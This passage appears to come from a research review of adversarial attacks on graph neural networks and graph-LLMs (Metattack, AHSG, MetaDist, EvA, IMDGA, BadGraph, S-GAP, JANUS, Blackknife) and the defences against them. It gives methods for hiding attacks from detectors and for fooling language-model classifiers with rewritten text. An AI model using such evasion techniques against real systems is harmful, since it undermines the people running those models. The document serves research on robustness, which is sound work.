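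The successful attacks differed between defences. Deleting links was disproportionately useful against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. This makes sense for GNNGuard, because a filter can't act on a genuine link that the attacker has deleted. In the CSBM, deletions change a node's class as fast as additions do, so an attacker who switches to deletions to get past a filter may change just as much meaning as before.

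The most damaging attack on each defence was nearly always one designed for it. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their attacked graphs as a minimum test for new defences, but they warn that passing it proves little. For example, SVD would partly pass if the test included only the graphs built to attack the other six defences.

An adaptive version of AHSG would have to choose edits that still work under the defence and reproduce the mixed hidden vectors. Against Jaccard filtering, it could be limited to links between papers that share enough words. This might cancel the three points that the filter recovers on Cora, or it might make the vectors harder to match and weaken the attack. Yuan and colleagues did not test an adaptive version, so their results give only an upper limit on the defended models' accuracy against a well-informed attacker.

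### How test choices change the result

The May 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues makes the opposite assumption, that neither attacker nor defender knows the other's method. It comprises more than 453,000 training runs, over three quarters of them used to tune models before any attack. The table shows the percentage of targets that a single edit caused each model to misclassify without retraining, averaged over six published attacks and a naive one.

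| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 26.7 | 25.4 | 30.6 |
| RGCN | 26.8 | 22.0 | 31.4 |
| Jaccard | 20.8 | 19.6 | 28.5 |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

GNNGuard performs far better than the others. RGCN did no better than the plain model on two of the three networks. It did similarly in the AHSG tests, recovering at most 0.5 points on Cora. The benchmark chooses its targets from the nodes that each model classified correctly before the attack, so these figures do not show how much a defence lowers clean accuracy. GNNGuard's advantage shrinks in absolute terms as the number of edits grows. Averaged over evasion and poisoning, attacks made it misclassify 5.5% of targeted nodes with one edit and 17.6% with five.

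The choice of target nodes greatly affects how often attacks succeed. Targets are usually chosen by the model's confidence and at random. Ngo and colleagues added the ten nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest, which lowered success rates by 9.8 percentage points on average. In one test on PubMed, the rate fell by 26 points for PR-BCD, a version of PGD that saves memory by considering only a random block of possible edits at a time. Because success rates fall much more for some attacks than for others, the choice of targets can change how the attacks rank.

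Attack success rates also differed with and without tuning, by 5.2 points on average and by between −16.4 and +19.1 points in individual cases. On two other kinds of graph neural network, tuning the models first lowered the naive attack by 2.7 places in a ranking of seven. AHSG leads its nearest rivals by at most 2.8 points of accuracy. Accuracy and success rate are different measures, but changes this large in the benchmark make it risky to draw conclusions from one set of models.

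An attack's success against a plain GCN is also a poor guide to its success against a defended model. The naive attack either links the target to a well-connected node from a random sample or deletes a link to a neighbour with a high attribute score. It was usually the weakest attack on undefended models in homophilous networks, but it was the strongest against GRAND in 26 of 30 tests. Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences designed for optimised attacks may not protect against simpler ones. A random baseline that ignores degree when changing links, like the one in the AHSG tests, would not reveal this weakness.

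On heterophilous networks, a low error rate under attack can be misleading. GNNGuard pruned every link in the Chameleon network, so no attack misled any target. This prevented false links from causing errors, but it also prevented the model from using genuine ones. If the links carry evidence about a node's class, such a model is over-robust in the sense of Gosch and colleagues, because no change in the links can alter its prediction. On Squirrel, the other heterophilous network, attacks still misled 31.4% of targets on average with GNNGuard, compared with 38.9% for a plain GCN.

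Ngo and colleagues state that the benchmark does not cover attacks designed to get around a particular defence. They did test a version of PR-BCD that follows the defended model's gradients, and it differed only marginally from the ordinary version. But the work on SVD shows that following these gradients may not be enough, because a defence can make them useless to an attacker and still be insecure. GNNGuard's low error rates on the three citation networks therefore measure its performance against an attacker who does not know that the filter exists.

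### Newer attacks than the ones in the AHSG tests

None of the attacks that Yuan and colleagues compared with AHSG is more recent than 2022. Two newer ones show how much stronger the opposition could have been. Peng and Xu's attack, MetaDist, poisons the graph before training, and its starting point is the way an ordinary loss wastes edits. Let $q$ be the probability that the surrogate gives to a node's right class. For the cross-entropy loss, the total size of the gradient with respect to the node's class scores is

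$$2(1-q),$$

which is largest when the model is already confidently wrong and the attacker has nothing left to gain. GraD uses a different loss, for which the size is $2q(1-q)$. At $q=0.1$ the two are 1.8 and 0.18, and at $q=0.5$ they are 1.0 and 0.5. GraD therefore concentrates on nodes about which the model is undecided.

MetaDist does the same with a stronger signal. It compares a teacher model, first trained on the clean graph, with a student trained on the attacked one. If $P$ and $Q$ are their predicted class probabilities for a node, the attacker looks for edits that increase

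$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

averaged over the unlabelled nodes. After each edit, the attacker trains the student again and updates the teacher slightly, so that the teacher's predictions do not become outdated.

With a 5% budget on Cora, MetaDist lowered a plain GCN's accuracy from 82.8% to 67.2%, while GraD lowered it to 69.5%. MetaDist's and AHSG's leads over GraD at this budget are not directly comparable, though they are close at 2.3 and 2.7 points, because AHSG's result comes from an evasion test and Peng and Xu treat GraD as a poisoning attack. The ProGNN tests are more comparable because both papers poisoned the graph. In those tests, AHSG beat GraD by 1.1 points at a 10% budget, and MetaDist beat it by 1.3 points at 5%. Nobody appears to have compared AHSG and MetaDist directly.

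Peng and Xu's results also make it possible to separate recovery from damage again, this time with poisoning throughout:

| Attack on Cora, 5% budget | Plain GCN afterwards | Recovered by RGCN | Recovered by SimPGCN | Recovered by ProGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self | 75.2% | 1.7 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| GraD | 69.5% | 4.2 | 8.7 | 10.4 |
| MetaDist | 67.2% | 4.6 | 9.7 | 11.4 |

The defences recovered more accuracy after more damaging attacks, but every defended model was still least accurate under MetaDist. Peng and Xu argue that the errors MetaDist causes are harder to correct because the model makes them with high confidence. The share of damage undone supports this only slightly. ProGNN undid 74% of the damage from MetaDist and 79% of the damage from GraD, and the differences were smaller for the other two defences.

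The other newer attack, *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), uses an evolutionary search instead of gradients. It starts with many random lists of edits, keeps those that lower the model's accuracy most, combines parts of them into new lists, makes some random changes, and repeats. This takes account of how edits work together, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to one link at a time. The paper shows that two edits can each lower the loss separately but raise it when combined.

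On Cora-ML with a 10% budget, EvA reduced a plain GCN's accuracy to 42.0%, while PR-BCD reduced it to 58.5% and AHSG, in Yuan and colleagues' tests, to 73.3%. The models had different training data, but their starting accuracy cannot explain the gap, because raising EvA's budget from 1% to 10% lowered accuracy by 33 points, whereas AHSG's full 10% budget lowered it by 12.6. EvA was also allowed about a third fewer edits per test node, by a rough calculation, because its budget is 10% of the links that touch the test nodes, while Yuan and colleagues' is 10% of all links.

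Much of EvA's strength comes from minimising accuracy directly. An older evolutionary attack, which used a loss similar to cross-entropy, left the GCN at 76.9% accuracy. Switching the objective to accuracy lowered this to 48.3%, and a better way of making random changes lowered it to 42.0%. AHSG maximises a conventional loss when it chooses its mixed vectors, so it may also be wasting edits.

EvA's edits may change far more meaning than AHSG's, and a test on synthetic graphs would show whether they do. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues also limited how much any node's number of links could grow, the GCN's accuracy at 10% was 56.1%. Even with this limit, which protects poorly connected nodes from the most extreme changes, the attack did more damage than PR-BCD did without one.

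EvA is practical for testing defences because it needs only the model's predictions. Researchers can attack a defended model directly, even if it uses an unstable decomposition or a hard filter, without first working out a substitute for each component. However, EvA needs a very large number of queries, which a real attacker might not be able to make. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that for many models, including some robust ones, a budget of about 5% lowered accuracy below that of a network that ignores links. Soft-Median-GDC, one of the two defences that had kept some advantage against adaptive attacks, did not fall below that level until the budget reached at least 20%.

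## Preserved meaning in text, added nodes and typed links

The attacks described so far mostly edit plain links. In many networks, nodes also carry text, such as a paper's abstract, and a reader can compare the text before and after an attack to judge whether its subject has changed. Attackers may also add nodes or rewire graphs with several kinds of link, and researchers then have to redefine "preserved meaning".

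### What the readers rated

*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* presents IMDGA, an evasion attack that replaces influential words in a node's text with substitutes that fit the context. If the prediction does not change, the attacker also deletes links that support it. The attacker sees the model's outputs but not its weights, and may replace up to 30% of the words. The table compares IMDGA on Cora with three attacks borrowed from text classification. The last column gives the share of correctly classified targets that each attack flipped when the language model SBERT encoded the text.

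| Attack | Text similarity | Perplexity | Readers' rating (1–5) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 0.917 | 638 | 3.25 | 23.3% |
| TextHoaxer | 0.914 | 619 | 3.29 | 16.7% |
| SemAttack | 0.954 | 498 | 3.49 | 4.4% |
| IMDGA | 0.955 | 197 | 3.57 | 95.2% |

Text similarity is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a language model computes for the old and new text. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, so fluent text scores low. The ratings came from three students, who scored coherence, fluency and grammar without knowing which attack had produced a text. Nobody asked them whether the paper still belonged to the same subject, so a well-written text on a different subject could have earned a 5. The comparison gives no scores for the original texts, so it is unclear how far below normal a rating of 3.57 is.

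High similarity is also easy to achieve. To explain the scores, the paper derives the bound

$$\cos(h',h)\ge 1-\rho^2(1-\gamma),$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the vectors of the old and new text, $\rho$ is the share of words replaced, and $\gamma$ is the lowest similarity allowed between a word and its substitute. With $\rho=0.3$, even completely unrelated substitutes ($\gamma=0$) would guarantee a similarity of 0.91. All four attacks score above that, so the measure says little about whether the meaning survived.

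The published examples are more reassuring. In an abstract on Bayesian decision theory, IMDGA changed "generalized" to "simplified" and "risk" to "cost" but kept "Bayesian". A specialist would object to the new claims but would probably still file the paper under the same subject. Two chosen examples cannot show how often this holds, but researchers could estimate it by collecting a few hundred classifications from readers.

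Deleting links can also change a node's true class by removing evidence for it. Many of IMDGA's attacks depended on such deletions, since without them its success on Cora fell from 91.8% to 66.1% in a test on 100 targets. The paper shows that the distributions of degree and homophily over the whole graph barely changed, but it uses no reference classifier and no separate detector. GNNGuard, tested only as a victim model, did slightly worse than a plain GCN, as the attack flipped 93.9% of its targets compared with 92.2% for the GCN. IMDGA was much less successful on ogbn-arxiv, a network of about 169,000 papers, where it flipped between 45% and 48% of targets.

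### Rewriting a paper into another subject

*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BadGraph, an attack in which a language model rewrites a paper's title to fit another class. The new title keeps some of the original words but is not meant to preserve the meaning. BadGraph also replaces a closely related neighbour with a dissimilar one from the class that the new title is meant to match. On Cora, the title is the only text the classifier receives.

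Both kinds of evidence therefore move towards the new class. In the CSBM, swapping one neighbour can leave two classes equally likely. The rewritten title could then make the new class more likely, and a model that changed its prediction would be right to do so. The table shows percentage accuracy on the attacked Cora papers for a GCN with SBERT vectors and for DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that classifies papers from a description of their text and links.

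| Classifier | No attack | Title only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9 | 25.6 | 67.0 | 17.0 |

The new titles alone lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by 46 points. A librarian who saw only those titles might have given the same answers. Chen and colleagues report no reader ratings, fluency scores or text similarity, so their results do not show which of the model's changed answers were errors and which were justified by the new titles.

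The same doubt applies to the defence results. RUNG, a model that gives suspicious links less weight, fell from 85.5% to 35.1%, well below the plain GCN. One likely reason is that the rewritten paper now resembles its false neighbour more than its real ones, so RUNG gives too much weight to the wrong links. Adversarial training recovered 1.6 to 3.9 points. Chen and colleagues did not test a detector.

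### The assumptions behind BadGraph's homophily bound

The case for BadGraph's stealth rests on homophily, measured as similarity between linked nodes. With $\delta$ for the size of the change in the graph's average homophily, Chen and colleagues state the limit

$$\delta\le C_1\,\varepsilon+C_2\,L\,\tau(b).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of edited links to all links, $\tau(b)$ describes how far a text's vector can move when the attacker changes at most $b$ words, and $L$ limits how sharply the text encoder reacts. The paper gives neither a proof nor values for the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. Since homophily cannot change by more than 2, any attack that edits at least one link satisfies the inequality if $C_1$ is large enough.

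The bound also assumes that a small change to a text causes a small change in its vector. But a single word can move a title from one subject to another, and BadGraph inserts a keyword for that purpose. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the target's representation moving close to that of its new neighbour, which the attacker chose because it was dissimilar. The drift therefore seems unlikely to be negligible for that target.

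The average stays stable mostly because there are few targets. If an attacker lowered the homophily of only 1,000 nodes in ogbn-arxiv from 1 to 0, the average over all 169,343 nodes would fall by just 0.006. In the experiment with 1,000 targets, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy dropped from 64.6% to 22.9%, while average homophily per link went from 0.8184 to 0.8182 and average homophily per node rose from 0.4257 to 0.4317. Spread over the targets alone, that rise of 0.006 would be about 1 per target, on a scale from −1 to 1. Either the attack also changed many neighbours' scores, or the average covers fewer nodes. A defender who examined the attacked neighbourhoods might therefore see a large change that doesn't show in the average.

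### Altered text in the training data

*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* seems to contradict these results, because it finds that attacks on text have little effect. It pairs each of eight text encoders based on language models with each of three graph neural networks, and compares the 24 resulting models with versions that use simple word-based vectors. The text attacks alter characters, words or whole sentences. With the simple vectors, models lost at most 7.9% of their clean accuracy to altered text and at most 15.5% to Metattack.

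However, these attackers changed only the texts of the training nodes, which made up a tenth of each network, and left the papers the model later classified intact. A model can learn a subject from a few garbled examples and still recognise an unaltered abstract. IMDGA and BadGraph, by contrast, alter the text of the node being classified. The study is good evidence that poisoning training text is a weak attack, but it does not test whether models resist text altered at prediction time.

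Its claim that language models improve robustness to textual attacks also depends on how robustness is measured. On PubMed, a network of diabetes papers, 20 of the 24 enhanced models lost a larger share of their accuracy than the corresponding simple model when sentences were rewritten. All but one of them were still more accurate after the attack, because they had started with higher accuracy.

Altered text did more harm when the links were poisoned too. For a GCN using the encoder E5-Large on PubMed, rewriting sentences alone lowered accuracy by about 4.3 percentage points. After Metattack had poisoned the links and lowered accuracy to 84.7%, the same rewriting lowered it by another 7.6 points. The textual attacks are supposed to preserve meaning, but the study checks this only through the encoders' vectors, which still grouped papers by subject.

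### Nodes that were never there before

An added node has no earlier meaning to preserve, so the test is whether it looks plausible. The existing node it links to already has a class, which the attack might change.

Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *JANUS*, constrain both the newcomer's attributes and its place in the graph. For the attributes, they compare the newcomer's vector $x$ with the vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of well-connected real nodes near the target, and penalise

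$$\min_{\gamma}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\gamma_j\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2\qquad\text{with}\qquad \gamma_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\gamma_j=1.$$

They describe this as an optimal-transport distance, which measures how far one distribution must be moved to match another. The printed formula, though, allows all the weight to go to the nearest real node, so an exact copy of any real node has a distance of zero. The standard distance would give every real node the same weight, $1/n$, and the added node with the smallest distance would then be their average. If two real nodes had the values 0 and 4, the printed distance would be smallest for an added node at 0 or 4, while the standard distance would be smallest at 2, which might look like neither. The algorithm they use to compute the distance normally enforces equal weights, so the experiments may have rewarded averages.

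For the structure, a second network learns to tell real neighbourhoods from altered ones, and the attacker tries to fool it. Hidden codes are meant to make the additions follow patterns across the whole graph.

Zhang and colleagues score stealth by the distance from each added node to the most similar real node and by the added node's similarity to its neighbours. They also use a separate detector, Isolation Forest, which flags points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. On a network of Amazon products, its AUROC was 0.48 for JANUS, about the same as guessing, and 0.90 for TDGIA with the homophily penalty. This is better evidence than a score that the attacker optimises, but it covers only one network and only node attributes. Bayram and Cordy's detector, which checks whether a node's attributes fit its surroundings, would be a harder test.

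With one added node and one link per target, JANUS raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 23.2% to 98.6% on the product network and from 19.1% to 60.7% on Cora. In most of these new errors, the attack probably left the target's correct class unchanged. The average product already has about 15 links, so one more should rarely change its most likely class. Cora's papers have fewer links, but even in the CSBM with weak attributes, one added link changes the class of only about one node in nine. Among the attacks in this group, the case for preserved meaning is therefore strongest for JANUS, although Zhang and colleagues did not set out to show this.

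Plausible added nodes can still be conspicuous in large numbers. Zhang and colleagues tested defences on Citeseer by adding 1,000 nodes to a network listed as having 3,327. GNNGuard then misclassified 60.4% of targets, but an operator could easily notice the network's 30% growth without a detector.

### Links that a language model finds plausible

*S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attacks graph language models, which are large language models adapted to use a node's text together with its links. It takes part of its set-up from *TrustGLM* (2025), which evaluates such models under attacks on prompts, text and links. S-GAP specifies in words which part of the target's topic to keep and what contrary evidence to add. This resembles AHSG's division into primary and secondary semantics, except that S-GAP deliberately adds evidence against the current prediction.

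The attacker either adds one node with at most two links, or revises the target's text and changes at most two of its links. A language model scores stealth by reading the texts at both ends of a link and rating the connection from 1 to 6. The table gives the percentage of links rated 5 or 6.

| Network | Genuine links | S-GAP, added node | S-GAP, edited target | BadGraph, edited target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
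| Cora | 66.9 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 41.6 |
| PubMed | 87.1 | 61.2 | 46.9 | 46.5 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 63.9 | 67.6 | 42.1 | 24.5 |
| ogbn-products | 52.4 | 26.8 | 35.3 | 22.6 |

A defender who flagged every link rated below 5 on Cora would flag 33% of genuine links and 31% of the links introduced by S-GAP's added nodes. On PubMed, the same rule would flag 13% of genuine links and 53% of those from edited targets, so the attack is much easier to detect there.

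BadGraph scores surprisingly high on Cora for an attack that selects dissimilar neighbours, presumably because the rewritten title matches the new neighbour. If so, the false link looks plausible because the paper's meaning has changed, and a high score is not evidence that the attack preserved that meaning.

S-GAP flipped between 23% and 57% of predictions when it edited the target, but only between 0.6% and 12.7% when it added a node. On Cora, the added nodes flipped at most 7.1%, far below JANUS's effect on a GCN. One likely reason is that JANUS could learn from the victim's responses and S-GAP could not. Another is that a language model relies heavily on the target's text, which an added node does not change. In Li and colleagues' tests on Cora, editing only the text flipped 41.7% of predictions by a model called TEA-GLM, while editing only the links flipped 8.3%.

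Li and colleagues also tried undoing every link change rated 1 or 2, and S-GAP kept at least 85% of its success. However, this filter uses the same kind of rating as the stealth score, so it is not an independent detector. Li and colleagues limit how far the edited text may drift from the original, but no reader or reference classifier checks whether the edited text still belongs to the same class.

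### The same kinds of link to different neighbours

In a graph with typed links, an attacker can keep the number of links of each type constant, as well as the total. *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) pairs every deleted link with a new one of the same type. One of its test networks connects films to actors and directors, and the task is to predict each film's genre. A film with three actors and one director still has three actors and one director after the attack. The attack also favours new neighbours whose attributes resemble those of the old ones, and tries to avoid changes that its own classifier would recognise as rewiring.

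None of this guarantees that the film keeps its genre. If three actors who appear only in horror films replace the actors in a comedy, the count for every relation stays the same, but the evidence for the film's genre changes. The film network's size matches a widely used version with 4,278 films and about four links per film, so Blackknife's largest budget of three swaps could replace about three quarters of a typical film's neighbours. The similarity rule makes such extreme swaps less likely, but nodes with similar attributes can still belong to different classes.

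Gao and colleagues never test whether the target keeps its true class after the attack, and one of their side experiments gives some reason to doubt that it does. A model given only each node and its direct neighbours correctly classified 91.8% of papers in ACM, a network of research papers, and 56.4% of films. Direct neighbourhoods can therefore contain much of the evidence about a class, although a good part of that evidence may come from the target's own attributes, which Blackknife does not change.

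The rule does help with stealth. Gao and colleagues trained a separate classifier to detect altered neighbourhoods and counted only the attacks that got past it. The table shows success rates, in percent, against one model, HGT. It compares Blackknife using three swaps with GHAttack, which makes the same number of edits but does not preserve degrees. DBLP is a network of researchers.

| Network | Blackknife, no detector | Blackknife, with detector | GHAttack, no detector | GHAttack, with detector |
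|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 84.3 | 64.7 | 23.5 | 6.8 |
| DBLP | 69.0 | 51.0 | 59.2 | 6.2 |
| IMDB (films) | 63.0 | 44.8 | 50.2 | 9.3 |

On DBLP, the detector stopped about nine in ten of GHAttack's successes but only a quarter of Blackknife's. The comparison does not isolate the effect of preserving degrees, because Blackknife also trains against a classifier. A simpler defence, which removed added links with unusually low similarity, made almost no difference on ACM and DBLP but lowered attack success on the film network to 54.2%. Gao and colleagues do not report how often their detector wrongly flags untouched neighbourhoods.

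## What an attacker gives up for stealth

JANUS and Blackknife did more damage than their rivals and also scored better on stealth. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, expect the opposite. They suggest that the more effective an attack is, the further its edits depart from genuine links, and the easier it is to defend against. This supposed trade-off combines three claims, each of which could be false on its own:

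1. Stealth constraints reduce damage. This would be false if a constraint ruled out easily detected attacks but the best remaining attack did just as much damage.
2. Preserving semantics reduces damage. This would be false if an attack lost nothing when limited to edits that leave every node's class unchanged.
3. Preserving semantics increases stealth. This would be false if, at the same budget, attacks that preserve more meaning were no harder to detect.

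A restricted attack can do more damage than an unrestricted one if it searches better, as AHSG may have done against PGD. A fair test of the first two claims should therefore run the same attack with and without the constraint.

### Where Metattack puts its edits

*Dealing with the unevenness* (Zhan and Pei, *Machine Learning*, 2022) studied where in the graph an attack's edits fall, a trace that budgets and degree tests don't capture. It introduced the Black-Box Gradient Attack (BBGA). Pei later co-authored AHSG.

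They used a version of Cora with 2,485 papers, with 10% for training, 10% for validation (labelled papers set aside for tuning) and 80% for testing. They sorted each attack's edits by how many of the two papers involved were in the training set, then trained a GCN on the attacked graph. The table shows the results in percent for a 10% budget.

| Attack | Both in training set | One | Neither | GCN accuracy |
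|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 8.3 | 90.5 | 1.3 | 71.3 |
| PGD | 19.3 | 78.6 | 2.1 | 76.9 |
| DICE | 1.0 | 17.3 | 81.7 | 79.6 |
| Random additions | 0.9 | 17.5 | 81.6 | 80.6 |

At every budget from 5% to 25%, more than 97% of Metattack's edits involved a training paper. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhan and Pei, 2021), an earlier version of the study, found that with a 20% budget Metattack made more edits between training papers than there were links between them before the attack.

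To find out whether this concentration matters, Zhan and Pei barred Metattack from touching training papers. In a separate test, they left the attack unchanged but swapped the training and validation sets before training the GCN. The table gives accuracy on Cora in percent.

| Budget | Metattack | Barred from training papers | Training and validation sets exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.0 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
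| 10% | 71.3 | 78.8 | 81.2 |
| 15% | 63.7 | 76.9 | 80.4 |
| 20% | 57.2 | 75.0 | 80.5 |
| 25% | 52.0 | 73.2 | 79.3 |

Exchanging the sets restored most of the lost accuracy without removing any false links. The defence works only if the attacker does not expect it, because an attacker who did could also target the validation papers.

Zhan and Pei measure the damage by purity, the share of a node's neighbours that have its label. At a 25% budget, Metattack reduced the average purity of training papers to 42.4%, while all other papers still averaged 70.3%. PGD lowered the training papers' purity only to 62.2%. Under Metattack, the model therefore learns from papers whose neighbours mostly belong to other subjects, then has to classify papers whose neighbours mostly share their subject.

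The counts work out to about 5.4 edits per training paper at this budget and 0.5 per other paper. The average paper started with 4.1 links, so Metattack has probably changed the most likely class of many training papers, but the model is still trained on their original labels. Many of the papers it then misclassifies still have the neighbours they started with. Applying a reference classifier only to the test papers could therefore show that their meaning is largely preserved, but miss the changes to the training papers that caused the errors.

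The concentration of edits on training papers should also be easy to see. If four in five edits add links, roughly as in Metattack, training papers gain an average of about three links each and other papers about 0.3. A defender knows which papers are in the training set and could notice this difference by comparing the average degrees of the two groups.

### Why concentration pays

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, confirmed the pattern and showed that it depends on the size of the training set. They divided each region's share of the edits by its share of the original links, so a value of 1 means that the attack neither favours nor avoids the region. These are their results for Metattack on Cora with a 10% budget:

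| Share of papers used for training | Density among training papers | Between the two sets | Among test papers | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.9 | 4.9 | 0.007 | 11.9 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 14.3 |

Metattack concentrates on whichever set is smaller. It did the least damage with a 50% training set, where it spread its edits almost evenly.

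Li, Liu and colleagues argue that an attack works by making the neighbourhoods of training and test nodes differ, and that a fixed number of edits changes a smaller set more. They prove the second claim for cross-class links added to the training set, in a simplified graph with two classes, equal degrees and Gaussian attributes. The theorem covers the difference between the two sets, not the loss of accuracy, but an experiment supports a connection between them. The attack became stronger when the false links between the two sets were made one-way so that only training nodes received information through them, and much weaker when only test nodes did.

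### How BBGA spreads its edits

BBGA is designed for an attacker who knows neither the labels nor which nodes are in the training set. It works as follows:

1. Spectral clustering, which groups nodes by the pattern of links, supplies substitute labels.
2. The attacker divides the nodes into five parts and trains a surrogate on each part in turn. For every possible edit, the attacker calculates how much it would raise each surrogate's loss on the other four parts.
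3. The attacker discards the half of the edits whose five scores vary most, because their effect depends on which nodes are used for training.
4. The attacker makes the remaining edit with the highest total score and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

A further rule forbids edits between papers with a Jaccard similarity below 0.01, which excludes little more than pairs with no words in common.

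About 81% of BBGA's edits on Cora touched no training paper, the same share as for random links. With a 20% budget, BBGA raised a GCN's error rate to 23.9%, compared with 21.3% for random links and 22.6% for a version of Metattack that also relied on clustering for its labels. Metattack with the real training set raised it to 42.9% at the same budget. Even with an 80% budget, BBGA reached only 37.1%.

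The 19-point gap between the two attacks mainly reflects what each attacker knows, since Metattack lost about 20 points when it had to guess the labels and did not know the training set. Li, Chen and colleagues better isolated the effect of spreading edits by modifying Metattack to distribute them evenly. GCN accuracy on Cora was 83.6% without an attack. Spreading the edits raised accuracy after the attack from 71.6% to 75.6% at a 10% budget and from 60.3% to 66.8% at 20%, which reduced the damage by about a third at the smaller budget and 28% at the larger one.

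An attacker might still accept that loss. If the defender swaps the training and validation sets, the concentrated attack at a 20% budget leaves accuracy at about 80.5%. Assuming the swap does not affect the even attack, spreading the edits evenly does more damage on average once the chance of a swap exceeds about a third.

### Reaching every node as a set-cover problem

Zhan and Pei also ask how many links an attacker must add to affect every node. In a two-layer model, they count a node as influenced if it is one end of a new link or a neighbour of either end. With $N[i]$ for node $i$ and its neighbours, a new link between $i$ and $j$ influences

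$$S_{ij}=N[i]\cup N[j].$$

The attacker wants as few of these sets as possible that together contain every node. This is the set-cover problem, a standard problem in computer science. (The definition is exact for models that take plain averages. In an ordinary GCN, a new link also changes the weights of its ends' existing links, so a weaker effect travels one step further.)

Suppose a graph has ten papers: an isolated paper Z, three hubs that all cite one another, and papers *a* to *f*. The attacker may link Z to any hub. Each such link influences Z, all three hubs and the papers in the table.

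| New link | Other papers influenced |
|---|---|
| Z to hub 1 | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |
| Z to hub 2 | *a*, *b*, *e* |
| Z to hub 3 | *c*, *d*, *f* |

A greedy attacker starts with hub 1, which influences the most papers, and then needs both other hubs to reach *e* and *f*. That takes three links, but hubs 2 and 3 alone would have been enough.

The example follows the proof's construction, which turns any set-cover problem into a graph with a hub for each set. A method for finding the fewest links would therefore also solve set cover. Conversely, listing the sets $S_{ij}$ turns the attacker's problem into set cover. Zhan and Pei prove this equivalence for two-layer models and attackers who only add links. Because set cover is NP-hard, nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the smallest solution.

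The smallest solution can be small even when it is hard to find, so the difficulty of finding it does not prove that even attacks need large budgets. In a graph made of two stars, for example, one link between their centres influences every node, however large the stars are. The evidence on budgets comes from running a greedy algorithm on real networks, without using papers that have more than five links.

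| Network | Links found by the greedy algorithm | Share of original links | Lower limit on the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 702 | 13.9% | 4.5% |
| Citeseer | 604 | 16.5% | 5.3% |
| Cora-ML | 1,006 | 12.6% | 4.1% |

The lower limits follow from a theorem that the greedy algorithm uses at most 3.1 times as many links as necessary here. They are close to an ordinary 5% budget, and allowing well-connected papers could reduce the number of links further. On the other hand, influencing a node is usually not enough to change its prediction. But an attacker can do serious damage without reaching every node, so the calculation makes it plausible that an attacker needs many links but doesn't prove it.

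### Spread-out edits and singular values

The second trade-off in the study concerns the SVD defence, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix. Let $E$ be a matrix with a 1 for every link that an even attack adds, and $U$ the same for an uneven attack with the same number of links, $\zeta$. The eigenvalues of $F=E^\top E$ and $W=U^\top U$ are the squares of the singular values of $E$ and $U$, which measure the strength of their patterns. The proof has four steps:

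1. The diagonal of each product counts the new links at each node. It adds up to $2\zeta$ for both attacks, so the eigenvalues have the same sum.
2. By assumption, the even attack has less variation in the number of new links per node and in the number of new neighbours that two nodes share.
3. The squared entries of $F$ therefore have a smaller sum than those of $W$. For each matrix, this sum equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues.
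4. Since the eigenvalues have the same sum but the squares have a smaller one, the eigenvalues of $F$ vary less.

For example, four new links between eight different papers give eight singular values of 1, while four new links from a single paper give two singular values of 2. The SVD defence is more likely to discard the patterns from the evenly spread attack because their singular values are smaller.

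The theorem compares variation, but the defence depends on the largest values. For example, the numbers 5, 5, 0 and 0 vary more than 6, 2, 1 and 1 and have the same sum, but their maximum is smaller. Zhan and Pei use Weyl's inequality to get from the added links to the whole attacked graph. This gives only an upper limit on the graph's singular values, so the uneven attack may have a higher limit without having a greater effect.

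Their results also suggest that evenness is not the full explanation. They compared BBGA with three other attacks in 60 settings, and BBGA came first in 45 and last in nine. Most of the nine are probably tests against the SVD defence, which they name as the exception to BBGA's success. Random links and DICE must have beaten BBGA in all nine, although both spread their edits just as evenly over training papers and other papers.

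An attack can spread its edits evenly in this sense and still concentrate them on a few nodes. *GUARD* (2022) ran three single-node attacks against many targets in Cora and counted how often they chose each paper as the other end of a false link. Among the 500 papers chosen most often, the top 50 accounted for almost 90% of the selections. Most of these recurring papers had at most two links. Zhan and Pei's classification of edits would not reveal this pattern.

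### What different stealth constraints cost

How much damage an attacker gives up to meet a constraint depends on how many of the most damaging attacks it rules out. Constraints on degree, clustering and homophily statistics rule out very few. Jo and colleagues found that attackers could sharply lower their scores on such statistics while losing at most two points of damage. Mujkanovic and colleagues left the degree test out of their attacks, partly because it had barely weakened earlier ones. BadGraph also gives up little damage to keep homophily stable, but this is because Chen and colleagues average homophily over the whole graph and attack only a few nodes.

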